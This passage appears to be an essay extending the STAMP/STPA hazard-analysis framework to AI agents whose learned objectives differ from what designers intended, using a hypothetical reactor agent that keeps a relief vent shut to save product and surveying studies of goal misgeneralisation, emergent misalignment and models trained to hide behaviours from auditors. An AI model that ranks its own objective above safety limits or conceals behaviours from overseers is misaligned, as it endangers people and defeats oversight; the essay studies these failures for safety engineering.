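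Each agent has one wrong number in the process that turns its beliefs into actions, which supports calling both flaws algorithmic. But λ affects every decision, whereas the threshold affects only one. If engineers wire the vent directly to a pressure gauge so that it opens at 10 bar, they fix the agent whose threshold is wrong, but the agent with the low λ still raises no alarm, skips the inspection and keeps the reactor running.

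How broad an error is doesn't depend only on whether an objective or a rule caused it. The software at the English chemical plant followed a rule to freeze every controlled variable after any fault, which could have caused trouble almost anywhere in the plant. And if the agent controls only the vent, a low λ does no more damage than a bad threshold.

An objective seems to differ from a rule in what it lets an analyst predict. An analyst who knows the freezing rule can predict the action: the controls will stay where they are, whether or not that is safe. If she knows that λ is 2, she can predict the result, that the agent will choose whatever yields more product, but the action will depend on what the agent can do, including with equipment the plant installs later. This matters for prevention because an engineer can correct a bad rule by finding the contexts where it goes wrong, but for a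 bad objective the list of such contexts grows with the agent's abilities.

A trained network has no variable labelled λ, and whether it contains an equivalent is an empirical question. If it doesn't, the agent's unsafe decisions may be a collection of separate bad rules, and the second objection is much weaker.

### Inadequate by what standard

In STAMP, the standard for whether a control algorithm is adequate is the system's safety constraints. Leveson introduces unsafe control algorithms as ones that may not enforce those constraints. The standard does not depend on what the controller is trying to achieve. This avoids much of the difficulty with learned policies, because even when nobody has specified the policy, the system has written safety constraints, such as that the reactor pressure must not exceed 10 bar.

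A control algorithm can do its own job very well and still be inadequate for safety. In 2014 a reactor exploded at the Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk in the Netherlands while operators were restarting it after maintenance. As Leveson describes it, the plant had an automatic protection system that kept liquid out of the flare, where the plant sent its waste gas. When the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, the system closed the route to the flare. This kept the liquid out, as designed, but it also trapped the gas that unexpected reactions were producing. That helped to cause the explosion, because the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle.

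The reactor agent's algorithm is effective in the same way. Keeping the vent shut saves the agent five tonnes of product and loses it the equivalent of 1.8, so an engineer who judged the algorithm by the agent's own objective would find nothing to repair. Designers at Moerdijk chose to keep liquid out of the flare, whereas nobody chose to put output ahead of the pressure limit, but both algorithms are inadequate by STAMP's standard. This helps prevent further explosions, because an analyst can find the algorithm inadequate without first establishing the agent's objective.

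The standard is also stricter than the one the designers used when they gave λ a high value. Leveson describes controllers as choosing actions so that the process achieves its goals while satisfying the constraints, and a constraint in this sense can't be traded against the goals. An agent with a λ of 1,000 would decline a precaution that gave up 60 tonnes to reduce the chance of a breach by 0.05, because it values that reduction at only 50 tonnes. Designers who express a safety constraint as a large penalty may therefore get an inadequate algorithm even if the agent learns exactly what they specified.

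Because the standard ignores objectives, an agent can be misaligned without having an inadequate algorithm, and vice versa. The agent with the wrong threshold has the objective its designers intended, but its algorithm is inadequate. The opposite happens if the agent with a λ of 2 controls a plant where every breach triggers an automatic shutdown that loses 500 tonnes. A breach now counts as a loss of 502 tonnes in the agent's objective, so even the inspection, which reduces the chance of a breach by 0.10, saves about 50 tonnes on average, more than it loses. The agent therefore takes all four precautions and enforces the constraint as well as its designers could wish, although it is as misaligned as before.

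An analyst who observed only this plant would have no unsafe control action to explain and no reason to ask about λ. STPA partly makes up for this because it has analysts consider a worst-case environment. A careful analyst would then ask what the agent does if somebody disconnects the automatic shutdown.

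## Whether learned policies contain goals

The reactor agent's λ measured how many tonnes of product it would give up to prevent a breach. Researchers who look for something similar in real trained networks usually call it a goal, and they have looked in four places:

- the reward that engineers used in training
- a planner inside the agent that predicts outcomes and scores them
- internal representations (patterns of activity in the network) that change what the agent does
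- an observer's description of the behaviour, in which case the goal need not be anywhere inside the agent

An analyst using STPA wants to know which of these belongs to the agent's control algorithm.

### The reward

The reward is the easiest to find, because engineers write it down, but it is a poor guide to what the agent pursues. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carry over to the new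 setting but it pursues something other than the reward.

The training method also used a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, and the acting network learns to reach situations that the critic rates highly. Langosco and colleagues checked the critic's estimates on 950 images from the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them, even though the reward was for reaching the coin. The researchers then replaced the end wall with one that the agent could pass through. The critic gave its highest value to a position just in front of the wall, but the agent kept going right, through the wall, all 114 times it got there.

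This agent uses neither the reward nor the critic after training, so neither is part of its control algorithm. An analyst who listed "collect coins" as the agent's objective because the reward specified it would predict the wrong behaviour.

The problem should be fixed in training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Varying the reward's position was less effective in a maze game where the reward was cheese. Even when the cheese appeared in several places near the top right corner, the agent kept relying on the corner until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

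### A planner that scores outcomes

Some agents are designed to plan. MuZero, a game-playing program, uses a learned model of its environment to search through possible moves and picks those with the best predicted long-run consequences. In such a system, an analyst can identify the component that scores outcomes and treat it as part of the control algorithm. A wrong λ would be a fault in that component, but if training produced the scores, she may be able to locate the fault without being able to interpret it.

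Most learned policies have no planning component, at least by design. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for one in an agent that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Planning helps because a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had trained on 250 million moves without a built-in model of the game. The researchers counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

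The researchers used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than the same classifiers did when given only the board. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a blocked route for a longer one. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

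To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without any edits, it took the short route. They then edited its internal activity so that it represented the short route as one it would never use and the long route as the way to start. When they edited the last of the agent's three layers, it solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels. With random edits of similar size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

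These plans belong to the agent's control algorithm on any reasonable reading, because editing them changes what the agent does. But the edits changed the agent's route without changing its aim, and Bush and colleagues were not trying to isolate whatever makes a solved puzzle count as better than an unsolved one. Engineers might similarly find, and even delete, the reactor agent's plan to keep the vent shut without learning why the agent had preferred that plan. Bush and colleagues also leave open whether agents with other designs would learn to plan in other environments, though they found some evidence of planning in a second game and a second type of network.

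### Representations that steer behaviour

Language models complicate the search because a user can give them a new goal with every prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B text maps of mazes and told it to move to a goal square one step at a time. Their probes recovered a rough map of the maze from the model's activity, and placed the goal square less than two steps from its true position on average. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, an average of 57.9% were correct on the recovered map.

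In STAMP's terms, the position of the goal square is a belief and belongs in the process model, though it looks like a goal inside the network. The instruction to go there came from the prompt, which is a control input. In another test, the researchers left a key in a maze with no door to unlock. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it, although the prompt didn't tell it to collect keys. The researchers suspect that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games. This attraction to keys is a better candidate for a learned goal than anything the probes found, but a weak one, since the model still reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs.

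Arghal and colleagues could not reliably steer the model by editing the representations they had decoded. Their edits changed its choices only when they edited every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Decoding a representation is therefore not enough to show that it is part of the control algorithm.

Work on emergent misalignment has produced better evidence of steering. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. When they asked it questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The figure for the later GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

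A second model was trained on the same insecure code, but in conversations where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. It did not become broadly misaligned. Both models were trained to write insecure code, so a rule such as "write insecure code" can't explain the difference. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the assistant's apparent intent in the examples.

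In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for a mechanism by comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity down into separate features, and narrowed 2.1 million features to ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced them. They propose that the model learns many characters from its initial training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them.

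*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona representation before any fine-tuning and tests it against matched random directions. This supports the idea that fine-tuning uses a representation the model already has. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), however, most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection to alignment. Among those that did, features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play grew stronger, while features for refusal and for being an assistant grew weaker.

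An analyst could reasonably count the toxic persona feature as part of the control algorithm and also use it as feedback. Wang and colleagues found that the feature became substantially more active when as few as 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misaligned answers at that level.

It is less clear that the feature is a goal. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as "diffuse, non-goal-directed" and distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation. A model that recommends bank robbery to one person and bad car maintenance to another isn't obviously working towards any result. An engineer who knows the feature is active knows what sort of character the answers will resemble, which is more than she would learn from a rule about insecure code but less than she would learn from λ. The misalignment is also fairly easy to reverse. After 35 short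 steps of further training on secure code, Wang and colleagues found only one borderline misaligned answer.

Planting an objective in a model allows a different test, because the experimenters know the answer. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it, and three did. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues extended the exercise to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They trained the models to conceal these behaviours, then had an AI investigator question each one and submit ten guesses, counting a run as successful if any guess was right.

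The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. Its best tool, in which another model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit. They had worked well for Wang and colleagues, who already knew which misbehaviour they were explaining, whereas the investigator had to discover it. With its best tool, the investigator identified 86.6% of behaviours taught through written descriptions and hidden by the milder concealment training, but a much smaller share of those taught by demonstration.

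Not all of these behaviours are objectives, and flattery could easily be a habit. But Sheshadri and colleagues installed all of them by adjusting the model's weights in a known way, and their investigator still often missed them. If engineers audited the reactor agent and found no hidden preference for output, an analyst should not treat that as proof that none exists.

### An observer's description

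The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system can have a goal even if no one has found that goal inside it. An observer who takes what he called the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever would serve its desires, given its beliefs. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Dennett thought that anything whose behaviour the stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the stance as a strategy that implies nothing about what the system is really like. The two readings disagree about whether the reactor agent really has a goal, but on either reading an engineer would check a description of the agent's goal by seeing how well it predicts the agent's behaviour.

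Langosco and colleagues turned a similar idea into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a path through a grid. Either an agent heading for some square produced it, or a "device" did, which is a policy that assigns moves to positions without any aim. They calculate the path's probability under each explanation, averaging over all the squares the agent might be heading for and all possible devices. If the path is more probable under the agent explanation, it counts as goal-directed.

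The method was tested on paths constructed for the purpose. One policy kept going to the place where the goal had been in training, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. Another had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started somewhere else, and the method gave it a probability of only 0.07. The calculation needs a list of possible goals with a probability for each, and it quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

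A policy already determines what the agent does with every input, so describing the agent's goals arguably adds nothing to a complete description of its policy. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, either by watching behaviour or by probing internal states. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds the intentional stance useful but harder to apply to language models than to people or animals. A model's apparent beliefs change easily with the context, and it may respond to a described situation by role-playing, so a goal that fits its behaviour in one conversation may not fit in the next.

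The policy determines everything the agent does, as the sceptic says, but nobody can work out what it will do by reading millions of weights. The only direct way to find out what it does in a situation is to run it there, and at a chemical plant the situations that matter most are the ones nobody wants to create. Describing the policy in terms of a goal lets engineers predict its behaviour in advance, though the prediction can be wrong. Before the experiment with the permeable wall, "get to the wall" and "keep going right" both fitted everything the CoinRun agent had done. They gave different predictions for the new wall, and only "keep going right" matched what the agent did.

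Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where it needed keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening chests. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect keys that it could never use. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys already in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. This behavior would be hard to predict from the reward, but it makes sense for an agent that collects keys.

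This reply shows that goals are useful for describing an agent, but not that the agent contains one. "Keep going right" is barely distinguishable from a rule, and Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation can occur in agents that run no optimisation process inside. So an analyst using STPA has no component to identify as the goal. She can still record the goal as a description of the whole control algorithm, which would help with the part of STPA where she looks for unsafe control actions in contexts that have not yet occurred.

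### Consistent errors and scattered errors

A goal predicts well only if the agent misbehaves consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent the errors of language models are by giving a model the same task many times and dividing its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no pattern.

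Suppose the reactor agent faces the same dangerous pressure in many test runs. If we score an open vent as 1 and a closed one as 0, the right answer is always 1:

| Share of runs in which the agent vents | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.9 |

The agent in the top row could have a low λ, or a rule with the wrong threshold. The agent in the bottom row occasionally fails to do the right thing. In this yes-or-no version, incoherence always equals the share of runs that go right, so a rare failure will look incoherent whatever its cause.

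Hägele and colleagues mostly used a version for probabilities over several possible answers. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and multiple-choice questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The models' errors became more incoherent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were at least as scattered as the smaller models', though this trend was noisy.

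Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that a network learns the right objective sooner than it learns to pursue it steadily. They expect the failures of future AI systems to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

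If they are right, Leveson's approach suits most AI failures well, because she designed it for industrial accidents. But their evidence comes from tasks with known right answers, where they believe the training objective was not seriously wrong. They say that where the objective is wrong, bias might come to dominate as models improve. The models they tested date from 2025, and more capable ones have since appeared.

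A model can also be biased without having a wrong objective. If it misunderstands a law of physics, for example, it will give the same wrong answer every time. Variable actions can still serve a single objective. An agent that cares only about output might keep the vent shut one night and switch off an alarm on another. An analyst looking for objectives should therefore measure consistency in the outcome, here high pressure and a full batch, as well as in the individual commands.

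The difference affects which repairs work. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They note that this is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, since it can't undo its actions and try again. A plant could still have several copies of the agent vote before anything happens. Voting would help if the agent randomly fails to vent one time in ten, but if every copy has a λ of 2, they will all vote to keep the vent shut.

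The reactor's four precautions suggest a way to tell which heading is enough. With the invented costs and risks used earlier, an agent opens the vent if its λ is above about 5.6, raises the alarm above 6, shuts the reactor down above about 211 and stops for the inspection above 400. Suppose an agent in tests vents and raises the alarm but refuses to shut the reactor down or stop for the inspection. Any λ between 6 and 211 accounts for all four decisions. It also implies that the agent will not use a new safeguard that costs 30 tonnes and reduces the chance of a breach by 0.10, because that would require a λ above 300.

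Suppose another agent doesn't raise the alarm but does stop for the inspection. No single λ fits, since the first decision requires a value below 6 and the second a value above 400. This assumes the agent judges the risks correctly, which its behaviour alone can't establish. The analyst has found separate faults in separate contexts. "Inadequate control algorithm" describes them adequately, and engineers can fix them one at a time. The label also applies to the agent that refuses to shut down or inspect, but it omits the value that connects the two refusals and can be used to predict the next one.

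## Where STAMP already mentions a controller's goals

"Inadequate control algorithm" leaves out the value behind the agent's refusals, and the list of causes in Leveson's book more or less lacks a category for what a controller is trying to achieve. Other writing within STAMP does address this. Leveson requires every controller to have a goal. One of her doctoral students named an inadequate goal as a cause of accidents in 2010, and her co-author on the *STPA Handbook* now has analysts ask about a controller's "desired end states". It is less clear whether any of them meant to include a goal that nobody gave the controller.

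### A condition for control, but not a cause of accidents

Of the four conditions for control that Leveson takes from Ashby, the one about goals reads: "The controller must have a goal or goals (for example, to maintain the setpoint)." In her next chapter she classifies the causes of accidents by going through the parts of a control loop and asking how each could contribute to inadequate control. She doesn't match these causes to the conditions, but it is easy to do:

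| Condition for control | Corresponding causes of accidents |
|---|---|
| The controller has a goal | None under that name |
| It can affect the process | Actuators work badly; commands get lost or arrive late |
| It has a model of the process | The process model is inconsistent, incomplete or incorrect |
| It can find out the state of the process | Sensors work badly; feedback is wrong, late or missing |

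In Leveson's diagram of an ordinary control loop, set points are inside the controller, next to the control algorithms. In her diagram of what can go wrong, the controller contains only an algorithm and a process model. A wrong goal can enter this second diagram only as a wrong input from a higher-level controller.

This makes sense for most of the controllers she was writing about. A bad goal usually comes from somebody else's control action, as when the occupant turned the thermostat's dial to 90, so listing it under a separate heading would count the same mistake twice.

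Leveson acknowledges that people are harder to fit into this scheme. In a short passage on context, she says analysts could treat people's value systems as inputs to the controller, but that this "oversimplifies their role and origin". In 2011 she thought it was too early to classify such influences. She also gives an example that resembles misalignment between organisations. Maximising profits is a legitimate goal for a pharmaceutical company, but it won't necessarily serve society's goal of safe and effective medicines. She uses the example to argue that engineers have to design the whole system, and doesn't make it a category of cause.

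Even if STAMP had a cause matching the goal condition, that cause would not cover the reactor agent, because the condition requires a controller to have a goal but not a good one. The agent has a goal, a working vent, an accurate model and a good gauge, so it meets all four conditions. On the night of the accident, the agent is in a sense controlling the plant, but toward its own goal rather than the operators'.

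### Preferences from above

Another version of the four conditions is more specific about what a goal has to do. *Safety management* (Wahlström and Rollenhagen, 2014) draws on experience at the Swedish power company Vattenfall and treats the management of nuclear plants and similar systems as a control problem. It also requires a model of the system, a way to observe its state and a way to change it. In place of a goal, it requires a preference function (elsewhere called a preference relation), which separates desired outcomes from undesired ones.

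A preference function also has to make trade-offs. Wahlström and Rollenhagen give the example of weighing the resources a control action uses against the time a system spends outside its desired states. The reactor agent's λ likewise sets how much product the agent will give up to prevent a breach. Wahlström and Rollenhagen suggest that designers could attach a large penalty to leaving the safe states, which amounts to a high λ, and they point out that safety can't be the only influence on a controller's preferences.

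In STAMP, a control loop gets its goals, norms and algorithms from outside, and the higher levels of a hierarchy provide set points and preference functions to the lower ones. On this view, a bad preference function is again an unsafe control input. The low λ came from outside in the sense that the developers' training process produced it, but no controller chose that value or sent it as an instruction.

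Another passage in their paper suits AI better. When the controller is a group of people, Wahlström and Rollenhagen also treat the group as a process that someone else controls. The state of that process is the group's values, motivation and competence. Their example is a small group that analyses incidents and recommends changes to the plant. They very much doubt that managers can observe the state of such a group. They also find it hard to say what the managers should prefer, since the managers have to judge both the quality and the number of the group's reports.

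The reactor's operators are in a similar position, because λ is part of the state of what they control and they have no gauge for it. Barrett and colleagues likewise placed an AI's divergent goals on the side of the controlled process. The agent is both a controller and a controlled process, so λ can also be part of its own control algorithm.

### Goals that controllers choose for themselves

Stringfellow (2010), in *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors*, a doctoral thesis that Leveson supervised, extends STPA to people and organisations. Its list of reasons why an individual controller acts inadequately begins with "inadequate control goal", which is separate from both the algorithm and the process model. Stringfellow divides it into three:

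- The controller doesn't know a goal that it needs in order to enforce a safety constraint.
- Achieving the goal violates a safety constraint.
- The controller ranks its goals wrongly.

The last of these describes the reactor agent well. Stringfellow's definition of a control goal also fits the agent, because it covers any plan, purpose or set point the controller is trying to achieve, whether or not anybody assigned it. A goal may come from a boss or a mission statement, but a controller may also choose among several goals according to its own view of which matters most at the time. Stringfellow says she adds only one requirement to STPA's, that a controller have a model of its organisation, so she apparently thought STPA already covered goals.

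So STAMP has had a category for objectives, but Stringfellow designed it for people, and her remedies depend on controllers being people. One of her examples is a hospital that tries to be more cost-effective by taking on more patients without adding staff or equipment. This puts patients at greater risk, and the resulting harm raises the cost of their care. She wants analysts to find cases in which controllers "inadvertently subvert" the system's goals while pursuing their own. She also wants the organisation to make its priorities clear and controllers to understand the reasons for the safety constraints.

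That may well work for a hospital manager who never wanted to harm patients and hadn't seen the connection. It would also work for the assistance agent, which tries to do what its operators want but may be wrong about what that is. It does not work for the agent with a λ of 2, which already knows the operators' priorities.

Stringfellow also thought that only people could adapt to unprecedented situations, and that even complex software therefore did not need a model of the organisation. This was reasonable in 2010. But an AI agent that decides whether to raise an alarm benefits from knowing who will respond and how, so a list of causes designed for people may now be a better starting point for AI agents than one designed for simple automated controllers.

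### Extensions for human operators

Later additions to STPA for human controllers mostly deal with problems other than goals. Thornberry (2014), in *Extending the human controller methodology in Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, added two categories of cause, for a total of five. The new categories are flawed detection and interpretation of feedback, and "inappropriate affordance of action". An affordance is an action that a person's surroundings seem to offer, as a handle suggests pulling. Neither category covers the controller's goals. Thornberry tried the categories on a proposed aircraft manoeuvre and held that the method applies equally well to automated controllers.

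France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, were interested in why an unsafe action may seem appropriate to the person taking it. They applied their extension of STPA to how pilots control an aircraft's pitch during stall recovery, using scenarios from the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447. France's thesis on the same extension, *Engineering for humans*, explains that it is needed because STPA makes analysts consider how the system leads people into error but gives them little guidance on why people behave as they do.

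Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016) do mention goals in an earlier presentation from the same line of work, *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, which studies a system that parks a car automatically. The unsafe control action they examine is that the driver does not brake when the car is parking itself and the computer fails to react to an obstacle. They first consider false beliefs that could explain this, such as the driver thinking the system is on when it has switched itself off. They then consider a driver who knows that the system is on, that it hasn't reacted and that the obstacle is there. This driver is in nearly the same position as the reactor agent, whose beliefs are all correct but whose vent stays shut.

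Green and colleagues suggest three explanations. The driver may not know that the brake pedal works while the system is on, may decide to switch the system off instead, or may still be waiting for it to react. The first and third are about beliefs (what the pedal does and what the computer will do next), even though the driver was supposed to have understood the situation correctly. Their last prompt is "Consider other driver goals", and "Goals" appears beside the part of their diagram where the driver selects an action. They give no example of such a goal, but one might be to see whether the car will stop by itself.

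So this extension does ask about the operator's objectives, but only in a single line.

### Thomas's list of responsibilities

The fullest treatment is more recent. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, presents a generic model of a controller that applies to people and machines alike. Analysts use it when a controller received correct information about a dangerous situation and still acted unsafely, which is one of the four classes of scenario in his method. They ask "Why would the controller make this decision?" and look for an answer in each part of the model:

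- its responsibilities, for example desired end states
- its control algorithm, or the rationale for its decision
- its process model
- the rules by which it interprets inputs and updates the process model
- its internal states or modes, including failure
- other inputs, which may conflict with the correct one

The method applies directly to the reactor agent, because the gauge correctly showed a pressure above the limit and the agent did not open the vent. The list also separates responsibilities from both the algorithm and the process model, as Stringfellow's list does with goals.

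Thomas adds that responsibilities can be fixed, dynamic or adaptive. Fixed ones are hardcoded in the design of the algorithm. Dynamic ones come from another controller in real time, as a control input. Adaptive ones are those the controller develops itself and changes as needed. A misaligned AI seems at first to have an adaptive responsibility, since its desired end state comes from the AI and not from its designers.

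The reactor agent is a poor match. Training gave the agent its preference for output before the plant opened, and the agent has never changed it. In that respect the preference is more like a fixed responsibility, except that nobody hardcoded it. An agent can also develop new responsibilities without being misaligned. If a fire keeps the operators busy one night and nobody else is watching a second reactor, the agent might take over its cooling. It would have adapted its responsibilities as needed, and the operators would be glad. The three kinds describe how a controller gets its responsibilities, whereas misalignment depends on whether its objective is the one its designers intended.

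There is also the word "responsibility", which in most of the STAMP literature means a duty that somebody assigns. Leveson, for instance, describes accidents in which two departments each thought that a repair was the other's job. If a responsibility is an assignment, it can differ from the objective that a controller pursues, and the combinations are worth separating:

| Assigned responsibility | Pursued objective | When the pressure passes the limit |
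|---|---|---|
| Output, within the pressure limit | The same | The agent opens the vent |
| Output, whatever the pressure | The same | The vent stays shut because of a bad assignment |
| Output, within the pressure limit | Output, whatever the pressure | The vent stays shut despite a good assignment |
| Output, whatever the pressure | Output, within the pressure limit | The agent opens the vent against its instructions |

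If an analyst asks which responsibilities would produce the closed vent and takes "responsibilities" to mean assignments, she will find the bad assignment but miss the misaligned agent, because its assignment was good. If she takes "desired end states" to mean whatever the controller desires, she will find both. Thomas's phrase permits either reading, though he seems to have been thinking mainly of assignments, since his template for this kind of flaw describes a controller that is responsible "by design" for always doing something. A small change to his list would have analysts ask both what the controller is assigned to achieve and what it actually pursues.

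### Three tests for a new category

STAMP needs a new category only if its existing terms cannot express the case, they do not prompt an analyst to look for it, or the case calls for a different remedy.

Loss scenarios are ordinary sentences, so an analyst can already describe misalignment in one. For example, the agent leaves the vent shut because its control algorithm would give up no more than two tonnes of product to prevent a breach. Except for "product", every term in that sentence is already in the *Handbook*.

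It does better at prompting analysts to look for misalignment. An analyst who had never heard of the problem, working through the list in the *Handbook* before the reactor starts up, would ask under control algorithms whether the rule for opening the vent is badly designed, badly implemented or out of date. Those questions would lead her to check the threshold, but not to ask what the agent will do when safety conflicts with its other goals. The parking study's single line about other goals would prompt that question if she thought to apply it to software, and so would Thomas's question about responsibilities if she read it broadly.

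There is little evidence about how well such prompts work. Thomas reports that his approach found previously overlooked causes in every application over eight years, including nuclear, space, aviation and automotive projects. But he developed the approach, and his claim is about all of it, not the entry for responsibilities. Stringfellow found her own taxonomy, a list, of limited use for social systems that had not yet had an accident, and went on to build a more structured technique based on guidewords. It seems plausible that a list would be of limited use for misalignment too. The label "inadequate control goal" doesn't help an analyst imagine specific situations, while the question "What would the agent do if venting meant losing the whole batch?" does.

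The cause hardly matters when choosing a remedy for the vent, because a mechanical relief valve that opens at the limit works equally well whether the problem is a blocked sensor, a wrong threshold, a bad instruction or a low λ. The cause does matter elsewhere in the plant, because a low λ also distorts the agent's other decisions, as we saw with the four precautions, including whether to stop for an inspection of the new valve. After fitting the valve, the engineers still have to retrain the agent or take those decisions away from it.

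Thomas includes changing a controller's responsibilities among the possible solutions to a scenario. When the assignment is at fault, the change is to write a better one. A misaligned agent's assignment was already correct, and stating it more clearly would change nothing, so the only useful change is to give the agent fewer responsibilities. This difference in remedy is the best reason for recording the objective in some form.

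### The case against adding one

The biggest risk of a category for objectives is that investigators would stop at "the AI wanted it," as they have often stopped at "operator error." Leveson holds that accidents have no root cause, and even when a part breaks, she has investigators ask why it broke and why nothing limited the damage. For the space shuttle *Challenger*, where hot gas escaped past a rubber seal, she asks why the design failed to contain the gas, why people chose that design, why nobody found the flaw during development, and whether another design might have done better.

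Each of these has a counterpart at the reactor. Why did training produce an agent that ranks output above the limit? Why did the plant's designers let the agent control the only vent? How did it pass its tests? Would a mechanical valve have been enough? An investigator who has already written "wrong objective" in the report may not go on to ask these questions. Leveson's book opens with a similar warning, a quotation from T. Cuyler Young about people who excuse themselves by pretending that technology has "a will, and a thrust of its own."

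Stringfellow uses the term "blame and train" for managers' habit of responding to an accident by firing the operators they blame and training the rest. The AI equivalent would be to withdraw the model and train another in the same simulator. The new agent may have entirely different weights and still end up with a low λ, for the same reason as the first.

Another objection is that an investigator can examine a blocked sensor line directly, but she usually has to infer an objective from behaviour. She could then end up putting whatever she can't explain into a category for objectives. If the plant's logs are missing for the hour before the accident, "it was pursuing something else" will fit almost any sequence of events and be difficult to refute.

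The case against a category for objectives is strong, but it mostly applies to using one carelessly. "Flawed process model" can end an investigation too early just as easily, and Leveson and Thomas warn against that without deleting the heading. Leaving objectives out also has a drawback, because an engineer who reads only "inadequate control algorithm" may correct the rule for the vent without examining the objective behind it. The evidence problem is a reason to require evidence, as investigators should for every other cause.

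On balance, a separate heading beside the process model and the control algorithm seems unnecessary. What analysts need is a question to ask of any controller that learned its behaviour: what does it pursue, does that differ from what it is assigned, and how did the difference arise? Thomas's list already contains most of this. The answer can go under the control algorithm, provided that the analyst writes it out in full. For the reactor, the scenario might read:

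> The agent does not provide the open-vent command when reactor pressure is above the safe limit, although its pressure reading is correct and it is responsible for keeping the pressure below the limit. It will give up at most about two tonnes of product to prevent a breach. In the training simulator, high pressure always triggered a shutdown, so an agent that pursued only output scored as well as one that treated the limit as a constraint. The acceptance tests used the same simulator, and the plant has no relief valve that works independently of the agent.

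Only one of the four sentences is about the agent's objective. The repairs an engineer could start immediately come from the last two.

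## Telling a false belief from a different objective

The reactor scenario includes the claim that the agent will give up at most about two tonnes of product to prevent a breach. An analyst would need evidence for that claim beyond the closed vent, because an agent with the right objective and a wrong estimate of the danger can behave the same way.

### Three controllers that act alike

Suppose, using new invented numbers, that opening the vent costs 10, a rupture costs 1,000, and the true chance of a rupture is 0.05 if the vent stays shut. Leaving it shut has an expected cost of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, so the agent should open the vent, which costs only 10.

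Agent A gives a rupture the weight its designers intended, but believes the chance of one is a tenth of the true chance. It computes 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 and leaves the vent shut. Agent B knows the true chance but gives a rupture a tenth of the intended weight. It computes 0.05 × 100 = 5 and also leaves the vent shut.

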